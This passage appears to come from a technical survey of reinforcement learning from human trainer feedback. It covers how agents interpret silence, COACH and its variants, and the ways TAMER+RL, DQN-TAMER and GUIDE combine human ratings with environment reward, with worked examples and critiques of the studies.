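| People | 462 | 413 |

The program marked any departure from a single winning strategy as wrong, while people approved of several good ones. Assuming that only one action is correct can therefore throw away useful feedback. Because the volunteers watched recordings, the experiment could not show whether people judge an action differently once they have seen the agent improve.

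### Silence as evidence

Policy Shaping makes no use of the actions that a trainer lets pass, and Cederborg's volunteers were silent about 30% of the time. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), propose a model in which the meaning of silence depends on the trainer's habits. In this model she first decides whether an action was right, and she is mistaken with probability ε. If she thinks it was right, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise rewards it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. The probability of silence is then

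after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

after an incorrect action: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

The table shows this calculation for four trainers who each misjudge one action in ten. The last column assumes the action was as likely to be right as wrong before the trainer had a chance to respond.

| Trainer's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a correct action | Silence after an incorrect action | Chance that an action met with silence was correct |
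|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Seldom does either | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Silence therefore acts as mild punishment from a trainer who mostly rewards, and as mild praise from one who mostly punishes. A TAMER agent can get stuck on a mediocre move if the trainer withholds reward but never punishes. An agent that accounts for her habit of mostly rewarding would instead treat her silence as a sign that the move was wrong and try something else.

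Loftin and colleagues used this model in two algorithms that use Bayes' rule to infer the target policy. SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) takes the trainer's habits as given, while I-SABL also estimates them from her feedback.

To find out what habits trainers have, Loftin and colleagues ran three studies in which people taught a virtual agent to chase away intruders. In the first two, the agent was a dog and the intruders were rats. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one edge of the screen, and the dog had to run towards that edge. They counted trainers as rewarding if they rewarded more than half of the correct actions, and as punishing if they punished more than half of the incorrect ones.

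The first two studies included many people who had trained dogs. Of 227 training sessions, 125 used mostly reward, 93 used both reward and punishment, 6 used mostly punishment, and 3 used little of either. In the first study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on reward alone, which is a common method with real dogs.

The third study recruited 211 people through Mechanical Turk and replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow in some sessions. The agent's appearance did not significantly affect how often people used each approach. About 86% of the sessions that Loftin and colleagues analysed used both reward and punishment, and only 11% were mostly reward. When a trainer responds to nearly everything, there are few silences to interpret, and the agent can learn little from them about whether its action was right. Modelling silence is therefore most useful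 with people like the dog trainers. Loftin and colleagues caution that the bonus they offered in the third study may have influenced how people trained.

Cederborg and colleagues tested fixed interpretations of silence on their Pac-Man data. The agent learned better when it counted silence as approval, even with feedback from people who had just heard that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. However, the recorded moves were better than random ones, and labelling every move in the videos "good" also worked better than labelling them all "bad". The result may reflect the choice of videos more than what the volunteers meant by saying nothing.

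### Repeated mistakes and fading praise

Policy Shaping and Loftin's model both treat a trainer's mistakes as independent, as if each were an accidental key press. One of Loftin's participants did report hitting the wrong buttons at first, and about 8.5% of the signals in the first two studies were wrong. But Cederborg and colleagues note that someone who misjudges an action once is likely to misjudge it again.

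Suppose a trainer with C = 0.8 wrongly believes that a certain turn is correct and rewards it three times. Policy Shaping then assigns a 98% probability to the turn being correct. If her second and third rewards only repeat the same belief, they add no evidence, and the probability should have stayed at 80%. The 16 trainers who rewarded every step onto the path would cause the same problem. Their feedback would lead the agent to assign a high probability of being correct to both walking towards the house and walking away from it, and more feedback would raise both probabilities.

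The two methods also assume that feedback on an action does not depend on how the agent has been behaving. Ho's trainers gave less and less praise for the same correct steps as the dog improved. Policy Shaping can cope with this if the trainer falls silent, because it ignores silence. An agent that interprets silence can unlearn a correct action. With the mostly rewarding trainer in the table, each reward multiplies the agent's estimated odds that an action is correct by 9, and each silence divides them by about 4.6. After ten rewards, fifteen silences are enough for the agent to rate the action as probably wrong, although the trainer may have stopped giving rewards because the agent now gets it right every time.

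Estimating the trainer's habits during the session helps only if those habits stay the same. In Loftin's first study, 10 of the 64 sessions that began with mostly reward ended with both reward and punishment, often after the agent had improved. By the end of such a session, silence no longer means what it did at the start, and a single estimate for the whole session would conflate the two meanings.

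## Feedback as a judgement relative to current behaviour

Policy Shaping and SABL do not allow for praise that fades as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) proposes that human feedback is *policy-dependent*, meaning that people judge an action against the agent's current behaviour. A trainer may praise an action when the agent usually does worse, and criticize the same action when the agent usually does better.

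A decline in praise is weak evidence on its own that trainers judge an agent relative to its current behaviour, because tired trainers also praise less. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether an agent's past behaviour could lead trainers to punish a step they would otherwise reward.

### One step after three histories

Workers on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without entering the green squares. They were told that earlier training had made their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw an example of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs went around them by a longer route that began with a step to the left, and good dogs took the shortest route around them. After every step, trainers set a slider that ran from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats.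 The software recorded their answers as numbers from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at 0.

Each dog made three trips. Its behaviour on the first two was bad, alright or good, depending on the trainer's group, and on the third it was always alright. Feedback did not change what the dogs did. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the groups' ratings of the first step of the third trip, since that step was the same in every group.

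| Dog's behaviour on the first two trips | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The ratings after bad behaviour differed from those in both other groups (p < 0.01 for each), which did not differ significantly from each other. Fatigue cannot explain the difference, because all the trainers had watched the same number of trips. The quality of the step cannot explain it either.

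The experiment does not show why the trainers responded as they did. They may have compared the step with the dog's usual behaviour. But some may have been teaching the dog in stages, first to avoid green and then to hurry, and others may have rewarded it because their earlier punishments seemed to have worked. Feedback also varied widely within each group. After bad behaviour, the mean was far below the median, so some people must have punished the step severely even though it was an improvement.

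### The advantage of an action

MacGlashan and colleagues express the comparison with current behaviour as the *advantage*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s), the expected return under the current policy, is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action. A positive advantage means the action is better than what the agent does on average in that state.

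Suppose three actions in one state have Q-values of 0, 1 and 2. The agent already behaves perfectly in every other state, as in a derivation by MacGlashan and colleagues, so these values stay the same while it learns what to do in this one.

| What the agent nearly always does | V | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
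| Worst action | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Middle action | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Best action | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

A trainer whose feedback equals the advantage would follow three practices that behaviour analysts recommend to animal trainers. First, her praise would diminish as the agent adopts the right action. If the agent takes the best action with probability p and the worst one otherwise, V is 2p and the best action gets 2 − 2p. This feedback is +1 when p is 0.5, +0.2 when p is 0.9 and zero when the agent always gets it right. Second, her feedback would be differential, with bigger improvements getting more reward. An agent that usually takes the worst action gets +2 for the best action and +1 for the middle one. Third, she would teach in steps, rewarding the middle action while it is an improvement and punishing it once the agent can do better.

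MacGlashan and colleagues argue that these practices also make training easier. When praise fades as the agent learns, the trainer doesn't have to keep rewarding what it already knows and needs no separate training phase. Stepwise feedback always gives the agent a direction in which to improve, even if finding the best behaviour by chance would take too long.

If we match the bad, alright and good dogs to the three actions, the advantage of the alright step is +1, 0 and −1 respectively. The trainers' mean ratings were 9.8, −18.3 and −10.8. The first rating has the right sign, but the dog that was alright all along received the harshest feedback when it should have received none. The experiment therefore supports policy-dependent feedback more than it supports the advantage as a formula for it.

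Earlier results also fit the formula poorly. Because V is the average of the Q-values, the advantages of the actions an agent takes average zero in every state. Trainers who gave exactly the advantage would reward and punish in equal measure, but 45 of Knox and Stone's 46 Tetris and mountain car trainers gave more reward than punishment. Once an agent behaves perfectly, no action has a positive advantage, but when Ho's dog walked in a loop after two perfect days, trainers still gave the loop a positive total of 0.67 on average.

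### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built the algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2019) uses an unrelated algorithm with the same acronym, Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, in which the trainer indicates which way to change an action, such as steering further left.

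An actor-critic algorithm has two parts. The actor is a policy with adjustable parameters, written θ, which set the probability of each action. The critic learns a value function and uses it to estimate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. This estimate is a noisy measure of the advantage. If people already supply something like the advantage, the agent does not need a critic, so COACH puts the trainer's feedback f in its place:

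θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action the agent took, and α is the step size. Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes that action more likely. Positive feedback moves them in that direction, and negative feedback moves them the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent receiving more feedback on actions it takes more often.

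Suppose an agent has one adjustable preference for each of three actions and uses the softmax, the usual formula, to turn these preferences into probabilities. All three preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 1/3. With a learning rate α of 0.3, a reward of +1 for turning left raises the preference for left by 0.2 and lowers the other two by 0.1. The probability of turning left rises from 0.33 to about 0.40. If the trainer stays silent, the feedback f is 0 and nothing changes, so the trainer can stop praising a well-learned action without weakening it.

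*Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions (2019)* points out that when a method multiplies feedback by the policy gradient, the feedback has little effect on actions whose probability is close to 0 or 1. COACH divides by π(s, a), which removes the problem near 0 but not near 1. If the agent turns left with probability 0.99 and the learning rate is 0.3, a punishment of −1 lowers the preference for left by only 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. The trainer therefore has to punish a well-learned mistake many times before the agent changes.

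### When COACH converges

The convergence claim rests on a known theorem about policy gradients. If feedback on an action averages Q(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) can be any quantity that doesn't depend on the action, the updates on average improve the expected return, and the policy converges to a local optimum. Small changes to the policy no longer help at that point, though a very different policy might be better.

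Both the advantage and Q satisfy this condition. Because v(s) can be any function of the state, the condition allows more kinds of feedback than the name "advantage" suggests. A trainer can add a constant bonus to all her feedback without doing harm on average. She can also misjudge what the agent usually does in the current state, because the mistake shifts her feedback on every action there by the same amount.

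The trainer also has to predict what the agent will do next, because Q depends on its later behaviour. Suppose she rewards a robot for turning into a shortcut, expecting it to drive through, but it does not yet know the way and gets stuck. Her feedback is then higher than Q for that turn, and the theorem no longer applies. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to look inside the agent to know its policy exactly, and that in practice she estimates it by watching.

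### Traces and delay

The basic update changes only the response to one situation. To let feedback reach earlier actions, COACH keeps an *eligibility trace* e, a running record of recent gradients in which older ones count for less:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

With λ = 0, only the latest action counts. On a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds, λ = 0.95 gives an action about a fifth of its original weight after one second. With λ = 0.9999, the action keeps about 83% of its weight after a minute. The real-time version of COACH keeps several traces and lets the trainer choose among them, so the trainer can use one button to judge the last moment and another to judge a long sequence.

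The software also allows for reaction time by adding each gradient to the trace d steps late. On the robot, MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6, or 0.198 seconds, which is about the fastest a person can react. A press then gives the most credit to what the robot did 0.198 seconds earlier, and less to anything before that. If a trainer takes half a second to respond, the step she meant to judge gets about 63% of the weight of the most heavily weighted step. TAMER's uniform window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds would credit both equally.

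### Three kinds of simulated feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a form of TAMER on an eight-by-five grid. The agent had to get from one corner to another without crossing the six squares between them. A program supplied one of three kinds of feedback. Task feedback was +5 at the goal and −1 on a forbidden square. Action feedback added +1 for every step along a best route. Improvement feedback was the exact advantage under the agent's current policy. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

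| Feedback | Q-learning | Simplified TAMER | COACH (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | learned well | could fail to learn | did poorly |
| Action | looped to avoid finishing | did slightly better than COACH | did well |
| Improvement | mostly struggled, with 14% of runs still doing badly after 100 episodes | began very badly, and 29% of runs never improved | did best |

With λ = 0.9, COACH also learned from task feedback, though more slowly than Q-learning. It was therefore the only one of the three to handle every kind of feedback, but no single value of λ was tested on all kinds.

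The figures for TAMER are weak evidence about the method Knox and Stone designed, because the simplified version added each signal to a running total, whereas TAMER corrects its prediction towards the latest signal. Old praise therefore stayed in the total even after the program had started to punish the action. COACH's success with the improvement feedback shows only that it works when its assumption holds, because a formula generated that feedback.

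### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

To test COACH on a physical robot, one of the paper's authors trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it chose whether to move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer gave feedback with a game controller. Its +1 and −1 buttons used the short trace (λ = 0.95), and its +4 button used the long one (λ = 0.9999). The robot's input consisted of image features that MacGlashan and colleagues had built to detect a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top.

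The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, to approach it when it was far and back away when it was near, and to back away when it was near and turn away when it was far. The trainer built the other two behaviours from parts. To travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, the robot learned to approach the ball and then turn away, and separately learned to do the same with the cylinder. It then moved between them when both were in view. To get the robot to go to the cylinder, the trainer taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and rewarded the whole sequence with +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

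COACH learned all five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including the time to check them. TAMER learned only the first three. It kept forgetting earlier lessons and had no way to reward a long sequence.

The study supports COACH less strongly than these results suggest. Its only trainer knew the algorithm and deliberately used fading and differential feedback, which suit COACH but not TAMER. MacGlashan and colleagues present the results as qualitative and give no scores for the finished behaviours. Knox took longer to train each behaviour on Nexi, but that robot had different tasks and sensors.

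### How a reward can make TAMER unlearn

MacGlashan and colleagues also constructed a case in which TAMER consistently forgot what it had learned. The robot had to stay still whenever the ball was present and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first rewarded it for staying near the ball with many rapid presses, which added up to a strong signal, and then taught it to move forward when the cylinder was alone. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

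Suppose that with both objects in view, TAMER's reward model predicts 3 for staying and 2 for moving forward. If the robot stays and receives a single press worth 1, the model lowers its prediction for staying, say to 1.8, because the reward was less than predicted. Moving forward now has the higher prediction, so the robot stops staying even though it was rewarded for it.

A trainer whose praise becomes fainter as the agent improves could easily lead it to abandon a good action. COACH avoids this because any positive signal strengthens the action, however weak the signal is. The same rule is a drawback when a trainer gives faint praise to mean "acceptable, but you can do better". TAMER can compare +1 for a mediocre action with +3 for a good one and choose the good one, while COACH strengthens whichever praised action the agent has just taken. To discourage the mediocre action directly, the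 trainer has to punish it.

### Deep COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw images. The resulting algorithm, Deep COACH, compresses the images with a pre-trained autoencoder, as Deep TAMER does.

Deep COACH also reuses feedback. Whenever the trainer responds, it stores her signal with up to ten of the latest steps, and it later trains on random batches of these sequences. It weights each step by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy at the time.

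This reuse conflicts with the idea behind the algorithm. If feedback is a judgement relative to the agent's behaviour at the time, it goes out of date when the behaviour changes. In the example with three actions, a trainer's +1 for the middle action should become −1 once the agent has learned the best action. The weights correct for how often the agent now takes the middle action, but they leave the stored +1 unchanged.

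The other main change keeps the policy's probabilities close to equal, so a few feedback signals are enough to change which action is most likely. The agent always takes that action. The theory requires it to choose at random according to its probabilities, but Arumugam and colleagues accepted this departure because people find random behaviour hard to judge.

Two members of Arumugam's team trained agents in a ten-by-ten room in Minecraft. In one task, the agent had to find a gold block in the centre. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach it reliably after a few episodes. Ordinary COACH, with a linear policy on the same compressed images, did not. It sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change this. Arumugam and colleagues suspect the cause was the jump from a large input to a small set of actions, but feedback also has little effect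 on actions the agent is already almost certain to take, which could produce the same symptom.

In the other task, the agent had to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Deep COACH learned this, apart from occasional lapses, while Deep TAMER stopped often and sometimes got stuck turning left and right. Each Deep COACH session took 10 to 15 minutes and used fewer than a hundred feedback signals. The comparison comes from five runs of the first task and three of the second, all by trainers who knew how the algorithms worked.

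Most of the feedback to Deep COACH was negative and came early, and the total fell as the agent improved. Arumugam and colleagues take this decline as a sign of policy-dependent feedback. But a trainer who punishes every mistake by a fixed amount also punishes less when the agent makes fewer mistakes. Feedback to Deep TAMER declined too, so the decline does not help decide between these two explanations.

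### The missing discount factor

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines what COACH learns from two kinds of feedback other than the advantage. In reward feedback, the trainer reports only how good the immediate result is. In policy feedback, she gives 1 for the action she would have taken and 0 for any other.

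They object that COACH leaves out the discount factor. In one example, an agent can go left and receive 4 and then 10, or go right and receive 10 and then nothing. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ and going right is worth 10, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. If γ is 0.3, left is worth only 7, but a version of COACH that gives later feedback full credit still goes left.

Setting λ to 0.3 would correct this choice, since λ also reduces the credit for later feedback. Shah and colleagues reply that λ cannot do everything γ does. The theory behind COACH also gives less weight to states reached late in an episode, but COACH weights an update at the tenth step as heavily as one at the first. This matters most when states share parameters, because improving the agent's behaviour in one state can then worsen it in another.

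A proposed variant, E-COACH (episodic COACH), clears the trace at the start of each episode, drops λ, and multiplies the update at step t by γ^t. With reward feedback, each action is then credited with the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, as in REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. With advantage feedback, the later signals average zero, so only the action's own advantage remains.

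Their abstract claims that the original COACH can behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback, but their detailed argument covers only reward and policy feedback. They accept MacGlashan's reasoning that COACH should converge under advantage feedback. Their criticism is therefore strongest for trainers who do not give the kind of feedback COACH was designed for.

The proof for policy feedback also has a gap. It assumes that the trainer keeps giving feedback after the agent reaches the goal, since it values her target policy at the infinite sum 1 + γ + γ² + …. If the episode ends at the goal, E-COACH has the same problem as other agents that maximize future reward. For example, in the three-square corridor with γ = 0.9, it would get more reward by pacing back and forth than by reaching the goal.

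Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH on a ten-by-ten grid with feedback from a program. E-COACH and Q-learning both performed well with all three kinds of feedback, although Q-learning had looped under similar feedback in MacGlashan's simulation. The two studies used different grids, and MacGlashan's program also gave +5 at the goal and −1 on forbidden squares. Neither comparison used human trainers, so they don't show which kind of feedback people would give.

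### Can trainers tell what the agent has learned?

Later work has often adopted the 2017 paper's interpretation of feedback as advantage. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks (2021)* presents it as the main alternative to TAMER, in which, according to the survey, trainers rate actions against a fixed ideal policy. *CANDERE-COACH (2024)*, which deals with mistaken feedback, builds on Deep COACH and treats each +1 or −1 as an estimate of the advantage. It allows a scripted teacher, which cannot show how people give feedback. Bahrpeyma extends the idea beyond human trainers to any signal that depends on the learner's current ability, such as a bonus for reaching situations it does not yet know well.

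MacGlashan and colleagues suggested studying what trainers believe the agent's policy to be, and how far that belief differs from the actual policy. A trainer who has not noticed an improvement will keep judging the agent against its old behaviour. If the agent now takes the best of the three actions 90% of the time, but she thinks it still takes the worst action half the time, she will give +1 for the best action when its advantage is only 0.2. *Assessing Policy Updates (2025)* notes that researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from feedback than to how users can tell whether their feedback improved the policy.

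## Combining trainer feedback with environment reward

A trainer can judge a move within about a second, but she makes mistakes and gets tired. A programmed reward is available for as long as the program runs, but in many tasks it is rarely nonzero. In chess, for example, the usual reward is 0 for every move until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, call human reward "rich yet flawed" and programmed reward "poor yet flawless". By "flawless" they mean that the programmed reward defines which behaviour is optimal, so even a badly written reward function counts as flawless when nobody wants the behaviour it favours.

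In Tetris, TAMER agents did better at first, but agents that learned from a programmed reward later overtook them. This suggested that an agent using both signals might learn quickly from the trainer and then keep improving without the trainer. Knox and Stone call this combination TAMER+RL.

### Four places where feedback can enter

A TAMER+RL agent has a model of human reward, Ĥ, and learns its own value estimates, Q, from the environment reward R. A weight β sets how much influence Ĥ has. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) name four ways to combine Ĥ with reinforcement learning.

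| Method | What Ĥ affects | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward the agent learns from | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
| Q augmentation | The value estimate, both in choosing actions and in learning | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
| Action biasing | Only the choice of action | Take the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
| Control sharing | Which policy makes the choice | With probability β (at most 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a); otherwise choose as usual |

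Reward shaping can change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose the three-square corridor has a programmed reward of −1 for every move except the last, which earns 0, and the trainer gives +1 for each step forward. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, finishing from square C is worth 1 and pacing back and forth forever is worth −5.26, so the agent finishes. With β = 3, finishing is worth 3 and pacing is worth 4.21, so the agent never reaches the goal. The optimal behaviour switches from finishing to pacing at a β of about 2.7.

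Action biasing and control sharing leave the reward unchanged. While β is high, the agent may follow bad advice even if its own value estimates are accurate. Once β reaches zero, the trainer affects the agent only through the experience she led it to collect. Sarsa(λ), the algorithm Knox and Stone used, estimates the value of the behaviour the agent follows, so its estimates also reflect the bias while it lasts.

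Q augmentation can lose its effect because the agent can learn a Q that offsets βĤ. At C, stepping back and then walking straight to the goal is worth −1.9 in environment reward. If βĤ wrongly adds 5 to the step back, the combined estimate is too high, and the agent lowers Q to −6.9, which brings the sum back to −1.9. This full correction requires a separate estimate for each action in each state and an agent that keeps trying them all. With coarser estimates, some of the error may remain. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi found too few studies that combine value functions in this general way to compare the approach conclusively with the others.

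A designer can also shape the reward without changing the optimal policy, provided the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ has the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ gives each state a score. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) uses this form for real robots whose environment reward is only 0 or 1. The form suits a trainer who judges how promising a situation is, but TAMER's trainers judge actions, and Knox and Stone found it hard to turn that feedback into useful scores for states.

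### Eight methods in mountain car

In their 2010 study, Knox and Stone took reward models from two of the 19 people who had trained mountain car agents, one with a typical result and one with the best. They kept each model, Ĥ, fixed while a Sarsa(λ) agent learned for 500 episodes from a programmed reward of −1 per step. They repeated this at least 30 times for each method.

They also tried four methods that are not in the table. They gave Ĥ to the agent as an extra input, set the agent's initial Q-values to a multiple of Ĥ, added an action that did what the TAMER agent would do, and used the highest Ĥ in each state as its score φ for reward shaping.

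With both reward models, action biasing earned the most reward over the whole run and was practically tied for the best performance at the end. Control sharing came second in total reward. These two were the only methods to earn more over the run than a TAMER agent using the best trainer's model alone.

The extra input consistently made learning worse. Knox and Stone suggest this was because each change to the input's weight altered the agent's estimates for every state and action at once. The scores φ had little effect, which they took as a sign that trainers mostly convey which action is better in a given state, not which state is better. But these trainers had been training a system that did not use information about which states are better, and they may have adapted to it.

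The best combinations improved final performance as well as learning speed. When Knox and Stone ran Sarsa(λ) alone for 1,000 episodes, its better version averaged 98.8 steps to the top in the last 100 episodes. Almost all the combinations that had beaten it after 500 episodes also beat this result.

The agent also needed different starting values. Sarsa(λ) alone did best with all values starting at 0, which is optimistic when every step gives a reward of −1. But when the trainer's model steered the agent towards a good move, experience lowered that move's value, while untried moves stayed at 0 and so ranked higher. Starting at about −120 reversed this, because a good move's value could rise as the agent practised it.

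Each method's result comes from the best of the four to six weights tried. Someone with a live trainer cannot easily run that many trials to choose a weight, so the 2012 study also compared how the four methods in the table performed over a range of weights. It repeated the mountain car experiment and added cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it and earns +1 for every step the pole stays up. One author trained the reward model for cart pole.

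On both tasks, action biasing and control sharing beat Sarsa(λ) alone and TAMER alone, over the whole run and at the end. They were also the most robust to a poorly chosen weight. Q augmentation did less well. Reward shaping made no significant difference in cart pole, even at its best weight.

Knox and Stone's explanation is that a model of the trainer is useful mainly for guiding the agent's choice of actions. Action biasing and control sharing guide that choice directly, and the agent learns accurate values from the results. Reward shaping affects the choice only by first distorting the agent's values. Q augmentation does both, and its performance fell between theirs, as this explanation predicts. Reward loops are unlikely to explain the cart pole result, since an agent there is supposed to keep the episode going for as long as it can.

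### Fading the trainer's influence

In the 2010 study, Knox and Stone multiplied the weight by 0.98 after each episode for reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing. This halves the trainer's influence in about 34 episodes and leaves 13% of it after 100. The four weakest methods had no decaying weight, and Knox and Stone concluded that gentle influence which fades smoothly works well. But those methods also differed in where they used Ĥ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fading.

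A fixed schedule works when training is over before the agent starts learning from environment reward. If a trainer can step in at any time, her influence should grow where she has just given feedback and stay low elsewhere. The 2012 study therefore keeps a record of recent training for each region of the state space. While training is switched on, each step raises the records of the regions the agent is in, up to a maximum of 1. While it is off, all the records decay. The weight at any moment is

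β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where fᵢ is how strongly the current situation belongs to region i, eᵢ is that region's training record, and c is the maximum weight. Suppose a car is mostly in a region with a full record (f = 0.8, e = 1) and partly in one with a record of 0.1 (f = 0.2). With c = 100, the value used for action biasing in mountain car, β is 100 × (0.8 + 0.02) = 82. In a part of the hill where nobody has trained the car, β is 0 and the car relies on its own values.

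One author trained all the agents in this experiment. Training sessions took about 8 minutes in mountain car and 15 in cart pole. Some began at the first episode and others after the agent had learned alone for 20 or 25 episodes. Action biasing and control sharing both earned more reward than Sarsa(λ), almost twice as much even in the condition with the smallest gap. But each condition had only three runs, too few to show statistical significance.

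Training from the first episode gave the best totals. To test whether the agent's earlier learning was worth keeping, Knox and Stone compared the two groups over equally long periods, each starting when the trainer began giving feedback. Agents that had already learned alone did better in three of four comparisons and about as well in the other. Knox and Stone call this conclusive, which is too strong for three runs per condition.

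Control sharing can make it hard for a live trainer to give clear feedback, a drawback these scores do not measure. It switches abruptly between two policies, so the agent may make good and bad moves in quick succession.

### DQN-TAMER and unreliable feedback

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, applied action biasing to agents with neural networks. One network learns Q from the environment reward with DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, and another learns Ĥ with Deep TAMER. The agent takes the action with the highest

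α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

The weights α_h and α_q both start at 1, and the software multiplies α_h by 0.9999 at every step, which halves it in about 6,900 steps. Setting α_h to 0 gives plain DQN, and setting α_q to 0 gives Deep TAMER.

Arakawa and colleagues tested how such agents cope with feedback that arrives late, arrives only sometimes, or stops altogether. In place of a human trainer, they used a program that gave +1 when the agent moved closer to its target and −1 otherwise. The agent had to either find the goal in an eight-by-eight maze or drive a taxi on a five-by-five grid to pick up and deliver a passenger. Each result combines 30 runs.

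In the maze, adding feedback to DQN's reward helped it learn faster when the feedback arrived without delay. When most signals arrived one or two steps late, this advantage disappeared because the agent credited them to the wrong moves. DQN-TAMER spread each signal over three recent steps and still learned well, even though it assumed that all three delays were equally likely when their true probabilities were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Less frequent feedback slowed every method that used feedback, and it slowed Deep TAMER most. When the program stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the environment and did best in both tasks.

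The evidence on wrong feedback is weaker. It comes from a demonstration in which a small robot car learned a real maze from a person's facial expressions, although the software misread approval as disapproval or the reverse about 15% of the time. Arakawa and colleagues report no comparison with other methods or with error-free feedback. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* also doubts that the simulated feedback reproduces real trainers' positive bias and shifting standards.

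The simulated trainer can also make systematic errors. It measures the distance to the goal in rows and columns and ignores the walls, so it may punish a step that leads around a wall. Suppose Ĥ predicts −1 for such a step and +1 for a step back into the dead end. Each needless move in the maze lowers the agent's return by only 0.01, so if γ is 1, the wrong step and the step back out lower it by 0.02. Even with perfectly accurate Q-values, the agent would follow the bad advice until α_h fell below 0.01, which takes about 46,000 steps. A faster schedule would correct this sooner, but it would also discard good advice before the agent had learned enough to do without it.

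### GUIDE and its learned trainer

GUIDE returns to reward shaping, the simplest way to use the trainer's feedback, and adds each mouse rating to the environment reward for that step. Zhang and colleagues argue that rating with a mouse interrupts people less than pressing buttons and lets them express degrees of approval. A steady stream of ratings also simplifies credit assignment, because the ratings only need to be shifted by a fixed delay. The team tested themselves to choose this delay, setting it to two seconds in Bowling and one second in the two maze tasks.

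The environment reward in the mazes was sparse. The agent received +10 for finding the treasure or catching its opponent and −1 for each step, and an episode lasted at most 15 seconds. With 10 minutes of human feedback, GUIDE's success rate in the mazes was up to 30% higher than that of the same learning algorithm without a trainer, and GUIDE reached that algorithm's final level in half the time. GUIDE had only a slight advantage in Bowling.

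Part of the benefit seems to come from better exploration. In the treasure task, GUIDE's agents had uncovered more of the maze after two minutes of feedback than agents learning alone, but the difference had disappeared by the end of training. This analysis included only agents trained by the 15 people, out of 50, who scored highest on six short tests of skills such as reaction time and mentally rotating shapes. People with higher scores generally trained better agents, so the average trainer may have helped exploration less.

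While a person gives ratings, a second network learns to predict them from the agent's situation and action. After 10 minutes the person leaves, and this network supplies the ratings for another 10 minutes. Unlike TAMER's reward model, it supplies rewards to a learner that takes future rewards into account. Zhang and colleagues wanted the agent to receive similar rewards after the person left, since a sudden change could disrupt its learning.

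The stand-in for the human trainer is the least tested part of GUIDE. Zhang and colleagues inspected its predictions on held-out runs and judged them sensible. They did not compare agents trained with it to agents that continued from the same point on environment reward alone, so the gains in the second 10 minutes may have come from the environment reward.

DQN-TAMER reduces the trainer's influence over time, while GUIDE keeps it at full strength after she has left by using a network to stand in for her. Like the stored feedback in Deep COACH, her ratings can go out of date as the agent improves, and the network would keep giving high ratings to moves that she might by then consider only adequate.

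### Stand-ins and takeovers in recent robotics

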